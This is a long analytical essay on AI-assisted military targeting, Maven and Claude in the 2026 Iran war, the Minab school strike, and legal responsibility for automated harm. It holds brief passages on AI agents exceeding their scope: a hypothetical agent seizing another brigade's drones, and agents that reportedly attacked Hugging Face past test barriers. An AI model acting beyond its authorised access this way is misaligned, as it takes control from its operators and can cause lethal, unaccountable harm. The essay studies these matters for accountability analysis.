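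This rule works for limits that the drone can measure correctly, such as the time on its clock. It does not protect an ambulance that the software has labelled a lorry, because by the drone's own measurements the attack is within its limits. It fails in the same way if false signals have corrupted the drone's position, or if the commander was wrong to assume that only the enemy drives through the valley.

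### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

A new chapter in the Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine describes a future in which AI, rather than people, initiates actions while people monitor the AI.

Letting an officer only object to a strike, instead of requiring the officer's approval, would reverse what happens when the officer does nothing. If the officer is distracted or unsure, a strike that needs approval doesn't happen, but a strike that the system starts on its own goes ahead. Patriot's automatic mode worked the second way.

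The doctrine also contains warnings, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. Forces must "exercise caution to avoid over-reliance on AI output without human oversight". Relying exclusively on AI raises "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and requires "unambiguous ethical guidelines", which the doctrine doesn't supply. An appendix on earlier attempts to automate targeting adds that automation "is not a replacement for human thinking". Commanders remain responsible for following the law of war and the rules of engagement, whatever tool they use.

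An officer can't tell from these warnings how much reliance is too much. It would be easier to follow a rule that set a minimum time for each review, or one that required the officer to see some evidence that didn't come from the software. Either rule would slow targeting, whereas the same document predicts that AI will "increase the tempo of operations".

The Pentagon says a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions". This assurance is compatible with the doctrine because it concerns the present, while the new chapter is about the future. But nobody has defined "critical". If the Pentagon decided that choosing individual lorries as targets was not critical, its assurance would still be true even if drones made that choice themselves.

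### Maven and Claude in the Iran war

The United States and Israel began their war against Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces used Palantir's Maven targeting system, which had Anthropic's Claude model built into it.

Maven began in 2017 as a narrow experiment to help analysts search drone footage. According to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026), it now combines satellite images, other sensor data and intelligence on enemy troops. In a recent demonstration, a Pentagon official showed it turning an observed threat into a plan of attack, weighing the available forces and presenting a commander with options. Claude lets people ask the system questions in ordinary language.

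Most of the public information about how Maven was used in Iran comes from unnamed people. Anews' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026) relays a Washington Post report in which two of them said that Maven and Claude had generated hundreds of possible targets before the attack, with exact coordinates, and ranked them by importance. One said that using the two together had reduced weeks of battle planning to near real time. The system also analysed the results of strikes. Trump had announced the break with Anthropic only hours before the bombing began, so the military used a model in the attack that it was supposed to be getting rid of.

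Officials have been vaguer. NDTV's *'Let AI Do It'* quotes Captain Timothy Hawkins, a spokesman for US Central Command, as saying that AI "helps soldiers make smarter decisions faster". Newsmax reported that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how well Maven had performed.

The scale of the campaign is better documented. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that more than 1,000 targets were struck in the first 24 hours and 13,000 by the end of the first month. These campaign totals don't show how many targets the software found, how many of its proposals were wrong, or how many an officer rejected. The headline of the NDTV article says Maven "fired" 900 strikes in 12 hours, but the article says humans pulled the trigger.

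According to the reports, Maven and Claude proposed and ranked targets, people approved the strikes, and the campaign moved very fast. Outsiders cannot judge from the published evidence whether the software selected targets well.

### A thousand targets a day

The pace of the campaign puts a limit on how long each approval can take. Suppose *R* people review targets, each working *H* minutes a day, and that *k* of them must look at each of *N* targets. The average time one reviewer can give one target is

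*t* = (*R* × *H*) / (*N* × *k*)

Nobody has published the number of reviewers in the Iran war, but an earlier use of Maven provides a starting figure. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes how the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven with 20 people to match a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000. Suppose 20 people work 12-hour shifts (720 minutes), and an analyst, a lawyer and an officer must each look at every target.

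| Reviewers | Targets a day | Checks per target | Time per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,000 | 3 | 4.8 minutes |
| 20 | 400 | 3 | 12 minutes |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 3 | 8 hours |

The second row is close to the war's later pace, which the Center for Strategic and International Studies put at 300 to 500 targets a day, according to Newsmax. The third row is unrealistic because most of the 2,000 people in the old cell would have had other jobs, but it shows what a staff can lose when software cuts it to a hundredth of its size.

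The averages also hold only if everyone shares the work. If only two senior officers may give final approval, and they alternate 12-hour shifts, the officer on duty has 86 seconds for each target. Rejections also reduce the average time per proposal. If reviewers reject half of the software's proposals, they must review 2,000 to approve 1,000, and the average falls from 4.8 minutes to 2.4.

This calculation probably makes the first day of a war look worse than it was, because planners would have studied many of the targets for weeks beforehand. An officer may need only a minute to approve an attack on an airfield that analysts have watched for ten years. But the analysts' work goes out of date, as reportedly happened before the strike on a school in Minab, and an officer who spends one minute on an approval is unlikely to notice.

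Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that the time operators have to check a target is "exceedingly small" and that "mistakes will be made". He also said that when software does most of the work of combining intelligence, a single design flaw can have outsized effects. A flaw in Maven could affect every target list it produces, not just the targets one analyst handles.

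### Whether people catch the machine's mistakes

An officer with plenty of time may still approve a wrong target because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt. The opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's sound advice.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) looked for both in an experiment with about 1,000 adults from each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell their own country's military aircraft from an enemy's and practised on five pictures. They then saw ten more pictures with some features hidden, and had seven or ten seconds to identify each aircraft.

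After about eight in nine answers, a supposed teammate offered advice, and the participant could then change the answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the teammate was an AI or a human analyst, whether it was thoroughly tested or still in testing, and whether its advice was right or wrong.

People changed their answer 23 per cent of the time after receiving advice. When the advice came from an AI, people with the least background in AI had about a 20 per cent chance of switching, compared with 25 per cent for those with a middling background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people who know nothing about AI tend to distrust it, while people who know a little tend to trust it too much. People who had identified every practice aircraft correctly switched less often than people who had got them all wrong.

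People were right to switch when the advice was correct, so this curve shows how much they relied on the AI rather than how often it misled them. The participants were also civilians answering a survey, with no lives at stake.

Kahn and colleagues dealt with some of these problems in a second study. In May 2025 they gave the same test to 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the first experiment. The comparison used the easier pictures, where a careful person could see the right answer. The cadets switched to a wrong answer from the AI in 3.9 per cent of trials, compared with 9.0 per cent for the comparison group.

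Those percentages seem to include trials in which the AI was right. For trials in which it was wrong, the study's statistical model gives about 8 per cent for the cadets and 18 per cent for the public. Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was well tested, whereas the public's rate hardly changed. This gives some reason to hope that officers will pay attention to test results.

The cadets were no better than the other group at accepting good advice. Both groups failed to switch to a correct AI answer in about 45 per cent of trials. This is a crude measure of aversion, however, and the totals suggest that it also includes people whose first answer was already correct.

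The study supports training, but it doesn't show that human approval would work in a war. The cadets were volunteers who earned a little course credit, took the test three years after the public did, and were not under fire. Everyone in the experiment also gave an answer before seeing the AI's. An officer going through a ranked list of targets sees the machine's answer first, which probably makes it harder to form an independent opinion. An army could follow the experiment's order by having a reviewer label the picture before the software's label appears, though this would take more of the 4.8 minutes.

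Better software may make its remaining mistakes harder to catch. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a machine that was consistently accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. A reviewer who has seen 500 correct labels in a row has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong.

The most famous case of the opposite mistake, overriding a system that was right, happened in 1988, when the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed 290 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, trusted their own wrong judgement instead. O'Connor notes that later investigations blamed human error by an overwhelmed crew within range of enemy aircraft.

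The *Vincennes* crew disbelieved correct information from their machine, and telling them to trust it would have helped the airliner. The Patriot crew that fired at the Tornado believed incorrect information, and telling them to doubt it might have helped the Tornado. Neither instruction works as a general rule. Both crews lacked enough time and independent information to find out whether the machine was right.

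The dispute over Lavender, which Israel used in Gaza to search databases of suspected militants, shows how little outsiders can learn about human review of such systems' suggestions. Early press reports described people approving Lavender's suggestions within seconds. Republic World's *Maven Smart System Explained* repeats a false-positive rate of 10 per cent without giving a source. The Israeli army denied that it used AI to identify militants, and described Lavender as a database that helped analysts cross-check intelligence. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of approvals within seconds were probably wrong, and that what happened reflected the confidence levels commanders had accepted under Israel's rules of engagement.

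If they are right, more careful reviewers might not have made much difference. Suppose a commander tells reviewers to approve any name that the system gives with at least 90 per cent confidence. Even if that confidence is accurate, as many as one name in ten could be wrong, and a reviewer who follows the rule perfectly will still approve the wrong ones. The fault would then lie with the person who chose the threshold.

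### Whether a machine would do better

People who favour more autonomy argue that a machine may make fewer mistakes than exhausted, frightened soldiers. The *Vincennes* is good evidence for this, since the people made a mistake that the machine did not. According to NDTV, several targeting experts also hope that more AI could catch errors that people now miss, for instance by comparing a target with public maps and flagging anything odd for a person to review.

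In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan in August 2009. Twenty hours into a 27-hour firefight, radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated that an enemy was approaching. He authorised his men to fire, they fired at the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded. He immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it.

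Ramos accepts that software might have detected a contradiction in the reports that day, but he objects to letting it make the decision. He argues that soldiers use context and behaviour to work out whether a child crouching by a road is playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, whereas software compares pixels with learned patterns. He thinks autonomous weapons may work in emptier places, such as the open ocean or high altitude.

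His own story complicates this argument, because human judgement failed even though he had, as he writes, every advantage a ground commander could ask for. His prediction that more data and computing power won't close the gap is also weaker than his account of what a soldier has to notice in a street. Identifying targets in the air isn't always as simple as he suggests, since the Patriot crews and the crew of the *Vincennes* both misidentified aircraft. But his distinction between informing a decision and making it is useful, because software that flagged a contradiction in 2009 could have prevented the shooting without any power to fire.

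The claim that machines err less also needs evidence from real wars, and the little public evidence is discouraging. In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) examined American strikes in Somalia, where Maven arrived in December 2017. He reports that civilian harm increased and finds no evidence that the AI reduced it. The military keeps secret which strikes involved Maven, so the comparison can't separate the software's effect from changes in the number of strikes or the rules for them.

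Shabibi also describes a strike in Syria in 2019, during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack that killed two men and maimed a third. The survivor told the American broadcaster NPR that they were farm labourers on their way home, but the US military rejected his claim. If he was telling the truth, neither Maven's detection nor the commander's approval established who was in the vehicle.

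Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", rather than whether a human or a machine decides. Before giving software any more authority, an army could have it and human reviewers judge the same targets separately, act only on the reviewers' decisions, and later investigate which had been right. Commanders would learn from a few thousand such comparisons where the software was better than the reviewers.

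Until someone publishes results like that, the safest extra function for targeting software is to flag reasons to delay a strike, such as a clinic on the map or two sensors that disagree. Software that can only delay strikes can't add a wrong target to the list, though it will sometimes let an enemy escape, which can get soldiers killed. Lewis says militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, and so don't get them.

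### Nuclear weapons

Governments have been firmer about nuclear weapons. The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review committed the United States to keeping a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to begin or end the use of nuclear weapons. In November 2024, President Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

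Neither statement is legally binding. A later president can replace a posture review, and the US–China statement is not a treaty and has no means of verifying compliance. Officials in both countries can still cite the US–China statement against a proposal to automate a launch. If the nuclear ban in the Senate's draft defence bill became law, a president would need Congress to repeal it.

A rule of this kind is easier to follow for nuclear weapons than for lorries, because there are far fewer decisions to approve and few commanders would want to delegate one to save a minute. The difficulty is the information the president relies on. If an AI system reports that missiles are on their way, the president may have only minutes to judge whether it is right, much like the Patriot crew that had one minute to judge a label. The 2022 promise addresses this danger more directly than a ban on letting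 AI decide, because it also covers the actions that inform the decision.

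## Who answers when a system does what nobody authorised

Suppose the drone in the valley destroys the ambulance and kills the driver and two patients. Their families might seek an answer from the state that sent the drone, the people who approved and launched it, or the company that wrote its software. NSPM-11 keeps accountability within the chain of command, but that chain runs from the president down to a sergeant. Different laws also apply to the state, its soldiers and its suppliers.

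### The state

Under international law, a state is responsible for what its soldiers do in their official role, even when they disobey orders. Article 7 of the 2001 articles on state responsibility, by the International Law Commission, a United Nations body that codifies international law, sets out this rule. When a state organ acts officially, its conduct counts as the state's own "even if it exceeds its authority or contravenes instructions". An organ is any person or body with official status under the state's law, such as an army or one of its officers.

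The rule predates the articles. In 1914 two Mexican officers demanded money from Jean-Baptiste Caire, a Frenchman living in Mexico, and killed him when they didn't get it. Nobody had ordered this, but in 1929 a claims commission held Mexico responsible because the officers had used their rank and the means the army had given them.

A drone, like a rifle, is not an organ of the state, so Article 7 doesn't apply to it directly. The soldiers who launch the drone are organs, so the launch is the state's act and the state is responsible for it. An AI agent that takes over a neighbouring brigade's drones is a harder case, since no soldier decided to do that. But soldiers started the agent and gave it a password that worked. A state remains responsible when a soldier exceeds orders, and it would be strange if it could escape that responsibility by giving the soldier's job to software. No international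 court appears to have ruled on the point.

The families would also have to show that the state broke an obligation, which is harder. The law of war requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and a state whose forces did so and still killed civilians by honest mistake may have broken no rule. The case would depend on whether it was reasonable to send that drone, with its known error rate, into that valley at that hour.

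Even a family with a good case may find no court that will hear it. The International Court of Justice hears disputes only between states that have accepted its jurisdiction, and the United States withdrew its general acceptance in the 1980s. National courts usually treat foreign states as immune from claims over what their armed forces do in war. American law lets people sue the government for negligence, but not over combat in wartime or injuries suffered abroad. Victims mostly depend on voluntary payments. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of those killed on Iran Air Flight 655, without accepting legal liability.

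### Commanders and operators

Command responsibility makes a superior liable for war crimes by subordinates. A prosecutor generally has to prove that a subordinate committed a crime and that the commander had effective control over that person, knew or should have known about the crime, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish it. Articles 86 and 87 of Additional Protocol I contain a version of this doctrine, and the armed forces of states that never ratified the protocol accept much of it as customary law.

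The doctrine fits a machine badly at almost every step. The drone can't commit a crime, because it has no intent. If its behaviour surprised the engineers and the testers, the commander could hardly have known about it beforehand. Nobody can punish the drone afterwards either, although a commander could ground it and report the fault.

The hardest question is how to judge a commander who knew the risk only as an error rate. Suppose tests showed that the drone mislabels one ambulance in 100. A commander who sends it past hundreds of ambulances knows that it will probably hit some of them, but doesn't know that it will hit any particular one. Command responsibility developed for officers who ignored signs that their troops were murdering people, and it gives little guidance on how high an error rate has to be before using the weapon becomes a crime.

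A commander who sends the drone into a town when officials had approved it only for an empty valley can also be guilty for that decision itself, and a prosecutor wouldn't need to treat the drone as a subordinate. War crimes usually require intent or, according to some courts, recklessness. American military law also punishes dereliction of duty, for which negligence can be enough, so an officer who ignored the test results could face a court-martial without having committed a war crime.

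Whether an officer was negligent depends on what the officer could have checked. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's website for professional discussion, describes a commander who receives a target from an ally's AI model with a confidence score of 0.94. The commander has 90 seconds to decide, and the legal officer has 30 seconds to advise. The commander didn't build the model, never reviewed it and can't fully audit it. The article argues that published Australian doctrine doesn't yet specify the standard for judging the decision.

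The law normally judges commanders by what a reasonable person would have done with the information available at the time. If the army had told this commander that the model was thoroughly tested, relying on it may have been reasonable, and the blame should move up to whoever gave that assurance. The Pentagon told NOTUS that responsibility rests with the operator and the chain of command, but that doesn't settle which person in the chain made the culpable decision.

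### Contractors

American service members generally can't sue their own government for injuries connected with their service, under a 1950 Supreme Court decision, *Feres v. United States*. They or their families therefore often sue the manufacturer. David Boyle, a Marine lieutenant, died when his helicopter crashed and he couldn't get out. His father sued the maker because the escape hatch opened the wrong way, as Legal Realist's *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp*, a case summary, recounts. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp* (1988), the justices created a defence for makers of military equipment, which applies when three conditions hold:

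- the government approved reasonably precise specifications;
- the equipment conformed to those specifications;
- the supplier warned the government about dangers that the supplier knew of and the government did not.

For the valley drone, the first condition would probably decide the case. If the government had specified that an operator must approve each vehicle within 60 seconds of the shot, and the drone followed that rule, the supplier would have a strong defence. A clause requiring "appropriate operator involvement" is imprecise, so a supplier that chose its own approval rule might have to defend that choice in court. The Pentagon's preference for flexible requirements could leave its suppliers more exposed to liability than they expect.

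The condition about warnings gives suppliers a reason to disclose faults, since they can lose the defence if they stay silent. But it covers only dangers the supplier knew about, which gives companies a slight incentive not to search thoroughly for them.

Lawsuits over deaths in combat face a further barrier. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed claims by families of people killed on Flight 655 against the government and companies that had helped build the ship's Aegis system. The court reasoned that neither the government nor the companies owed a duty of care to people the military attacked in an authorised action, even if the attack was a mistake. The ambulance driver's family would face the same argument.

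In April 2026 the Supreme Court narrowed military contractors' protection from lawsuits arising from combat. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* reports that in 2016 an employee of the contractor Fluor set off a suicide bomb at an American base in Afghanistan, wounding a soldier, Winston Tyler Hencely, who later sued the company for negligence. The justices voted six to three to let the suit proceed, according to Miller Chevalier's *Supreme Court Further Exposes Military Contractors to State Tort Liability* (2026).

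Hencely claimed that Fluor had broken the military's instructions on supervising the man. The U.S. Supreme Court held that a federal interest in combat could block such a claim only if the conduct "can fairly be treated as the military's own conduct or decision". Justice Samuel Alito argued in dissent that such suits could intrude on wartime decisions and foreign affairs, as FOX 26 Houston's *Supreme Court allows wounded veteran's lawsuit against Texas-based company to move forward* reports. His concern is reasonable, since a jury assessing a contractor's work on a base may end up judging how the army ran the base.

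The Fluor decision could matter when an AI agent goes beyond its scope, because the military didn't authorise what the agent did. But the plaintiff would still have to show that the supplier was at fault, for instance by ignoring signs in its own tests. If soldiers had given the agent its tools and password, the supplier would reply that the military made the dangerous choice. FBT Gibbons' *No blanket immunity on the battlefield* notes that the Court distinguished Fluor's contract, which was for services, from the purchase of equipment in Boyle. A subscription to an AI model has features of both, so lawyers will probably argue about which case governs it.

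### The argument for a responsibility gap

Some philosophers think the problem goes deeper than the law. Robert Sparrow made the best-known version of the argument in *Killer Robots* (2007), which runs roughly as follows:

1. Fighting a war is permissible only if someone is justly responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. A sufficiently autonomous weapon makes choices that its designers and users can neither predict nor control.
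3. The programmers aren't responsible for those choices if they told the buyer about this risk.
4. The commander isn't responsible either, because it is unfair to blame people for choices they didn't make and couldn't control.
5. The machine isn't responsible, because nobody can meaningfully punish something that can't suffer.
6. Nobody is therefore responsible for the deaths, and it is wrong to use the weapon.

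Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who make their own choices but aren't fully answerable for them. He had in mind machines much more advanced than the valley drone. Testers can measure that drone's error rate, and a commander can move its map boundary.

The most common objection is to the fourth step. Commanders who launch a weapon they know is unpredictable choose to risk other people's lives, and they are responsible for that choice even if they didn't choose the particular victim. Likewise, a driver who takes a lorry with untested brakes through a town is responsible if the brakes fail. Sparrow accepted that armies already hold commanders responsible for artillery in this way, but he thought doing so became less fair as weapons became more autonomous.

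The reply still holds despite that objection if the commander knew about the risk and could have refused it. If the Pentagon told the commander that the drone was reliable, the officials who approved the drone took the risk. The remaining difference is one of degree, because gambling with lives is usually a lesser wrong than murder. Families may feel that a charge of negligence is too small for the death of a child, as they may after an ordinary accident.

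Another reply is that states are already responsible for their weapons and commanders can already face charges for negligence, but no one is both able and willing to enforce the rules. Rebecca Crootof, a legal scholar, proposed in *War Torts* (2016) that states should pay for serious harm by autonomous weapons even when no individual is guilty of a crime. Families could then receive compensation without having to identify a culprit, although states would have to agree to this first.

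Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026), in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*, agree with Sparrow. They point to emergent behaviour, which nobody designed, and argue that autonomous weapons create a "moral buffer" between people and their responsibility. Such a buffer is a good reason to make people sign for their decisions, but it doesn't show that nobody made any decisions.

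For weapons now in use, the enforcement reply is stronger. Agents like those that attacked Hugging Face come closer to what Sparrow described, because they pursued a plan that no person had given them. Even there, OpenAI chose the test and built the barriers, so one can ask whether it took reasonable care.

### Many hands and the nearest operator

Responsibility can also disappear without any autonomous machine. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this "the problem of many hands" in 1980. When many officials contribute to an outcome, it may be hard to find one who did enough to deserve the blame.

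The ambulance case might have involved an engineer who trained the software on too few ambulances, a tester who flew the system only in sunshine, an official who accepted the results, a planner who assumed that civilians had left the valley, and an operator who had five seconds to decide. Each could reasonably have expected somebody else to catch the mistake. If investigators excuse them all for that reason, the army will conclude that no one needs to change anything, even though three people died.

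The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that the nearest human operator often takes the blame when an automated system fails, even if the operator had little control over it. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish examined accidents such as the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. The Air France autopilot disconnected when ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots suddenly had to fly an aircraft whose instruments disagreed.

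The Mark 14 torpedo fits the pattern Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", in which a person takes the blame for a system they had little control over. The torpedo's faults hurt submarine captains more than the bureau that built it. A few famous accidents can't show how often this happens, and the pilots of Air France Flight 447, one of her examples, did make serious errors. If the Pentagon puts a person "in the loop" mainly so that somebody is responsible, that person may become a crumple zone too. An operator can fairly answer for an approval only if they had the time, information and power to refuse.

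### The Kunduz hospital

On 3 October 2015 an American AC-130 gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), and killed 42 people. Nobody had authorised an attack on a hospital. The intended target was a building a few hundred metres away that Taliban fighters had reportedly seized.

US Central Command published a redacted investigation in April 2016. The aircraft had taken off in a hurry, without a full briefing or the list of protected sites, which included the hospital. Some of its communications failed. After the crew moved away from a suspected missile threat, the targeting system pointed to an empty field when they entered the coordinates. They looked for a nearby building that matched the description they had heard, and settled on the hospital. When the aircraft later moved closer, the system pointed to the correct building,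 but the crew kept the hospital as their target.

The aircraft fired on the hospital for about half an hour. MSF had given the military the hospital's coordinates beforehand, and MSF staff phoned and texted officials during the attack, but their warnings didn't reach the crew in time to save it.

The military disciplined 16 people, including a general. The punishments included removal from command, reprimands, counselling and retraining. Nobody faced criminal charges, because the investigators concluded that the crew hadn't known they were attacking a hospital, and the military reserved the term "war crime" for intentional acts. MSF and some lawyers disagreed, arguing that recklessness could be enough. MSF also asked for an independent international inquiry, which never took place.

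People made the decisions at Kunduz, and some of their careers suffered for it, so the case is poor support for the claim that a military machine answers to no one. The problem of many hands didn't prevent discipline, because investigators could trace a sequence of failures from the briefing to the cockpit. But the military investigated itself, chose the punishments and decided that no court should hear the case.

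### The Minab school

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) puts the death toll at more than 150, including at least 123 children. In March, The Week's *Inquiry blames US for deadly strike on Iran school* put it at 175 or more.

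Iran now puts the death toll at 168, including 123 children aged seven to 12, according to *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026) from Sputnik International, a Russian state outlet relaying Iranian state television. In Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*, a journalist said that only Iranian government sources had confirmed a number. The American government hasn't published one. The figures differ by a few dozen at most, and by all of them the strike killed a great many children.

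The target data were years out of date. The school's grounds belonged to a neighbouring naval base until 2015, but by 2017 walls and separate entrances divided the two. A satellite image from 2018 shows painted walls and a football pitch. The school had a website, and online maps labelled it. One American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database.

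Officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry told the newspaper about other missed chances. The order for an overwhelming first day left less time to check targets. Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's civilian-harm staff by roughly 90 per cent, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. That team did not review the site. Such reviews weren't mandatory, and the officials couldn't say whether one would have caught the error.

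At this pace, even a very small error rate in a database can produce a disaster. Nobody has published the real rate, but if one entry in 1,000 wrongly described a civilian building as military, and targets were a random sample of entries, a list of 1,000 targets would have a 63 per cent chance of including at least one such building.

### AI's part at Minab

According to the same officials, Palantir's Maven system listed the site under its old classification and included it among the targets recommended for the first day. Work on target lists that used to take hours had taken minutes. Some staff relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent information, though it isn't clear why.

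Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. People familiar with its contracts said that the government keeps primary responsibility for the data. They added that users often understand a tool differently from how the contract describes it. An officer at Central Command may have believed that Maven performed a check that was not in the contract.

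After the strike, Palantir added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. One person familiar with the work said it had already caught some anomalies. This shows that such a check was possible, but it doesn't prove Palantir was negligent for not building it earlier. American courts generally don't accept a later repair as proof of negligence, because doing so would discourage repairs.

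The public evidence doesn't show that AI chose the school by itself, or that Maven did anything outside its permissions. It also doesn't establish how much of the ranking the software did, whether Claude had any role in this target, what the reviewers saw on their screens, or who gave final approval. The classification was already wrong when Maven processed it. People working for hours instead of minutes might have looked at a recent photograph, or they might have trusted the database too.

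These accounts also come from unnamed officials who may want to shift blame to software, staff cuts or another office. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* attributes the same findings to Bloomberg, so the newspapers are probably repeating one set of interviews.

### The state of the Minab inquiry

In early March, Stewart and Ali reported in *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150* that military investigators thought American forces were probably responsible for the strike. Central Command then appointed a general from outside the command to lead a formal investigation. In July, Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that Democratic senators wanted the findings within a week. The same month, CNN reported that the military had delayed a related intelligence review, according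 to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*.

The officials said that by September the investigation had been nearly complete for months. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that advisers to Hegseth intended to hold the report until after the elections at the earliest. The Pentagon insisted that the investigation was still under way. As of early December, after the elections, the Pentagon does not appear to have released the report. More than nine months have passed since the Minab strike, whereas Central Command published its findings on Kunduz in just under seven.

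A United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, at Minab and in Lamerd, where a strike killed 22 people. It said the failure to verify the school "went beyond negligence". The mission's findings aren't binding, and "reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would need. The mission also couldn't compel the Pentagon to hand over its targeting records.

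President Trump first blamed Iran, and in July he doubted that anyone would ever be able to say what had happened. The United States still hasn't publicly accepted responsibility. If American forces fired the missiles, there is little doubt that the strike is attributable to the United States, whatever the database contained.

It is less clear which individuals should answer for it. The candidates include the people who kept the database, the staff who trusted Maven, the officer who approved the target, and the officials who set the pace and cut the civilian-harm teams. If the published report shows that only an analyst or the approving officer was disciplined, the case will fit Elish's pattern. So far nobody is publicly known to have been punished, and the machine's involvement is the least important reason for that.

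### The evidence an inquiry needs

Investigators have to separate a bad label from a bad order, and both from a bad record that everyone trusted.

| Evidence | What it can establish | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| System log | The label, the time, what the operator saw and pressed | The unit, or a supplier that runs the system |
| Model version and settings | Whether the same input produces the same mistake | The supplier or programme office |
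| Data as they stood that day | Whether people had fed the system false information | Intelligence agencies |
| Orders, rules of engagement and approvals | What each person had authorised | The chain of command |
| Test results, warnings and waivers | Who knew about the fault beforehand | The supplier, testers and reviewing officials |

Investigators need the exact version of the model so they can run it again on the picture of the ambulance. If the supplier has deleted that version, they can only guess from its successor how it behaved. A general-purpose model may also answer differently each time, so one correct rerun proves little. Investigators would need to run it hundreds of times with the original prompt, tools and settings, and count how often it repeats the error.

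At Minab the data are probably the most important evidence. Somebody has presumably corrected the school's classification since, so investigators need a copy of the database as it stood in February, along with the 2019 note and a record of who could read it. The orders they collect should include those about speed and staffing, since both affected how carefully anyone looked.

A unit can create some of this record with little effort. The Cove proposes that an operator say aloud the recommendation, its confidence score, the model's identity and the source of the data, and that the commander acknowledge each before approving. It also proposes a flag for suspect data or a recently updated model, which would trigger a review after the strike. The exchange takes some of the 90 seconds, but it prevents a later argument about what the commander knew. The Senate's proposed repository of failures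 could then show whether other units had seen the same fault.

### Who can demand it

Inspectors general are watchdogs inside government departments who can demand their department's documents. Brest (2026), in *Pentagon inspector general leading oversight of Iran war*, reports that the inspectors general of the Pentagon, the State Department and the foreign aid agency USAID began a joint review of the war in June. They can see classified records that a journalist can't. But the defense secretary can by law block an investigation by the Pentagon's inspector general to protect operational plans or intelligence, although Congress must then be told. The president can also dismiss an inspector general, as Trump did with the Pentagon's in January 2025.

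Congress can hold hearings, issue subpoenas and withhold money. Members of the minority party can do little more than write letters, and more than 70 Democrats sent Hegseth one about civilian casualties on 8 October. Democrats will control the committees from January and can then use subpoenas to pursue the same questions. The House defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the armed services committee its final report on Minab within 30 days of completion. The Pentagon could postpone that deadline indefinitely by calling its investigation "ongoing", so a fixed date would be harder to avoid.

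The Pentagon has also limited what lawmakers can see. Sputnik International's *Pentagon Limits Congressional Oversight of Iran War* (2026), citing American media, describes a memo of 3 March in which Hegseth ordered the department to stop supporting lawmakers' trips to the Middle East unless he approved them. It adds that officials restricted the information given to watchdogs. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Former Pentagon officials say Hegseth blocking senators from visiting Gulf bases* that Senator Chris Murphy accused the Pentagon of hiding the war's true costs after officials turned him away from a base in Qatar. The danger of a war zone justifies some limits on visits, but it doesn't justify keeping reports from senators.

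Courts can order parties to produce evidence, but a plaintiff first needs enough facts to bring a plausible case. The law firm Bracewell (2026) points out that Hencely got those facts largely from the Army's investigation of the bombing. A family that never sees such a report may be unable to sue even if it has a valid claim.

In November a Tehran court began hearing a suit by families from Minab against the American government. Tehran Times' *Tehran court opens hearing into Minab school bombing lawsuit against US* reports that the judge visited the site and that an expert matched debris to a Tomahawk, while the defendants sent nobody. Iran says it has also begun proceedings in the United States and four European countries. The Iranian court can examine the wreckage and hear survivors, but the targeting records are in America, and the court is not neutral because Iran is at war with the United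 States.

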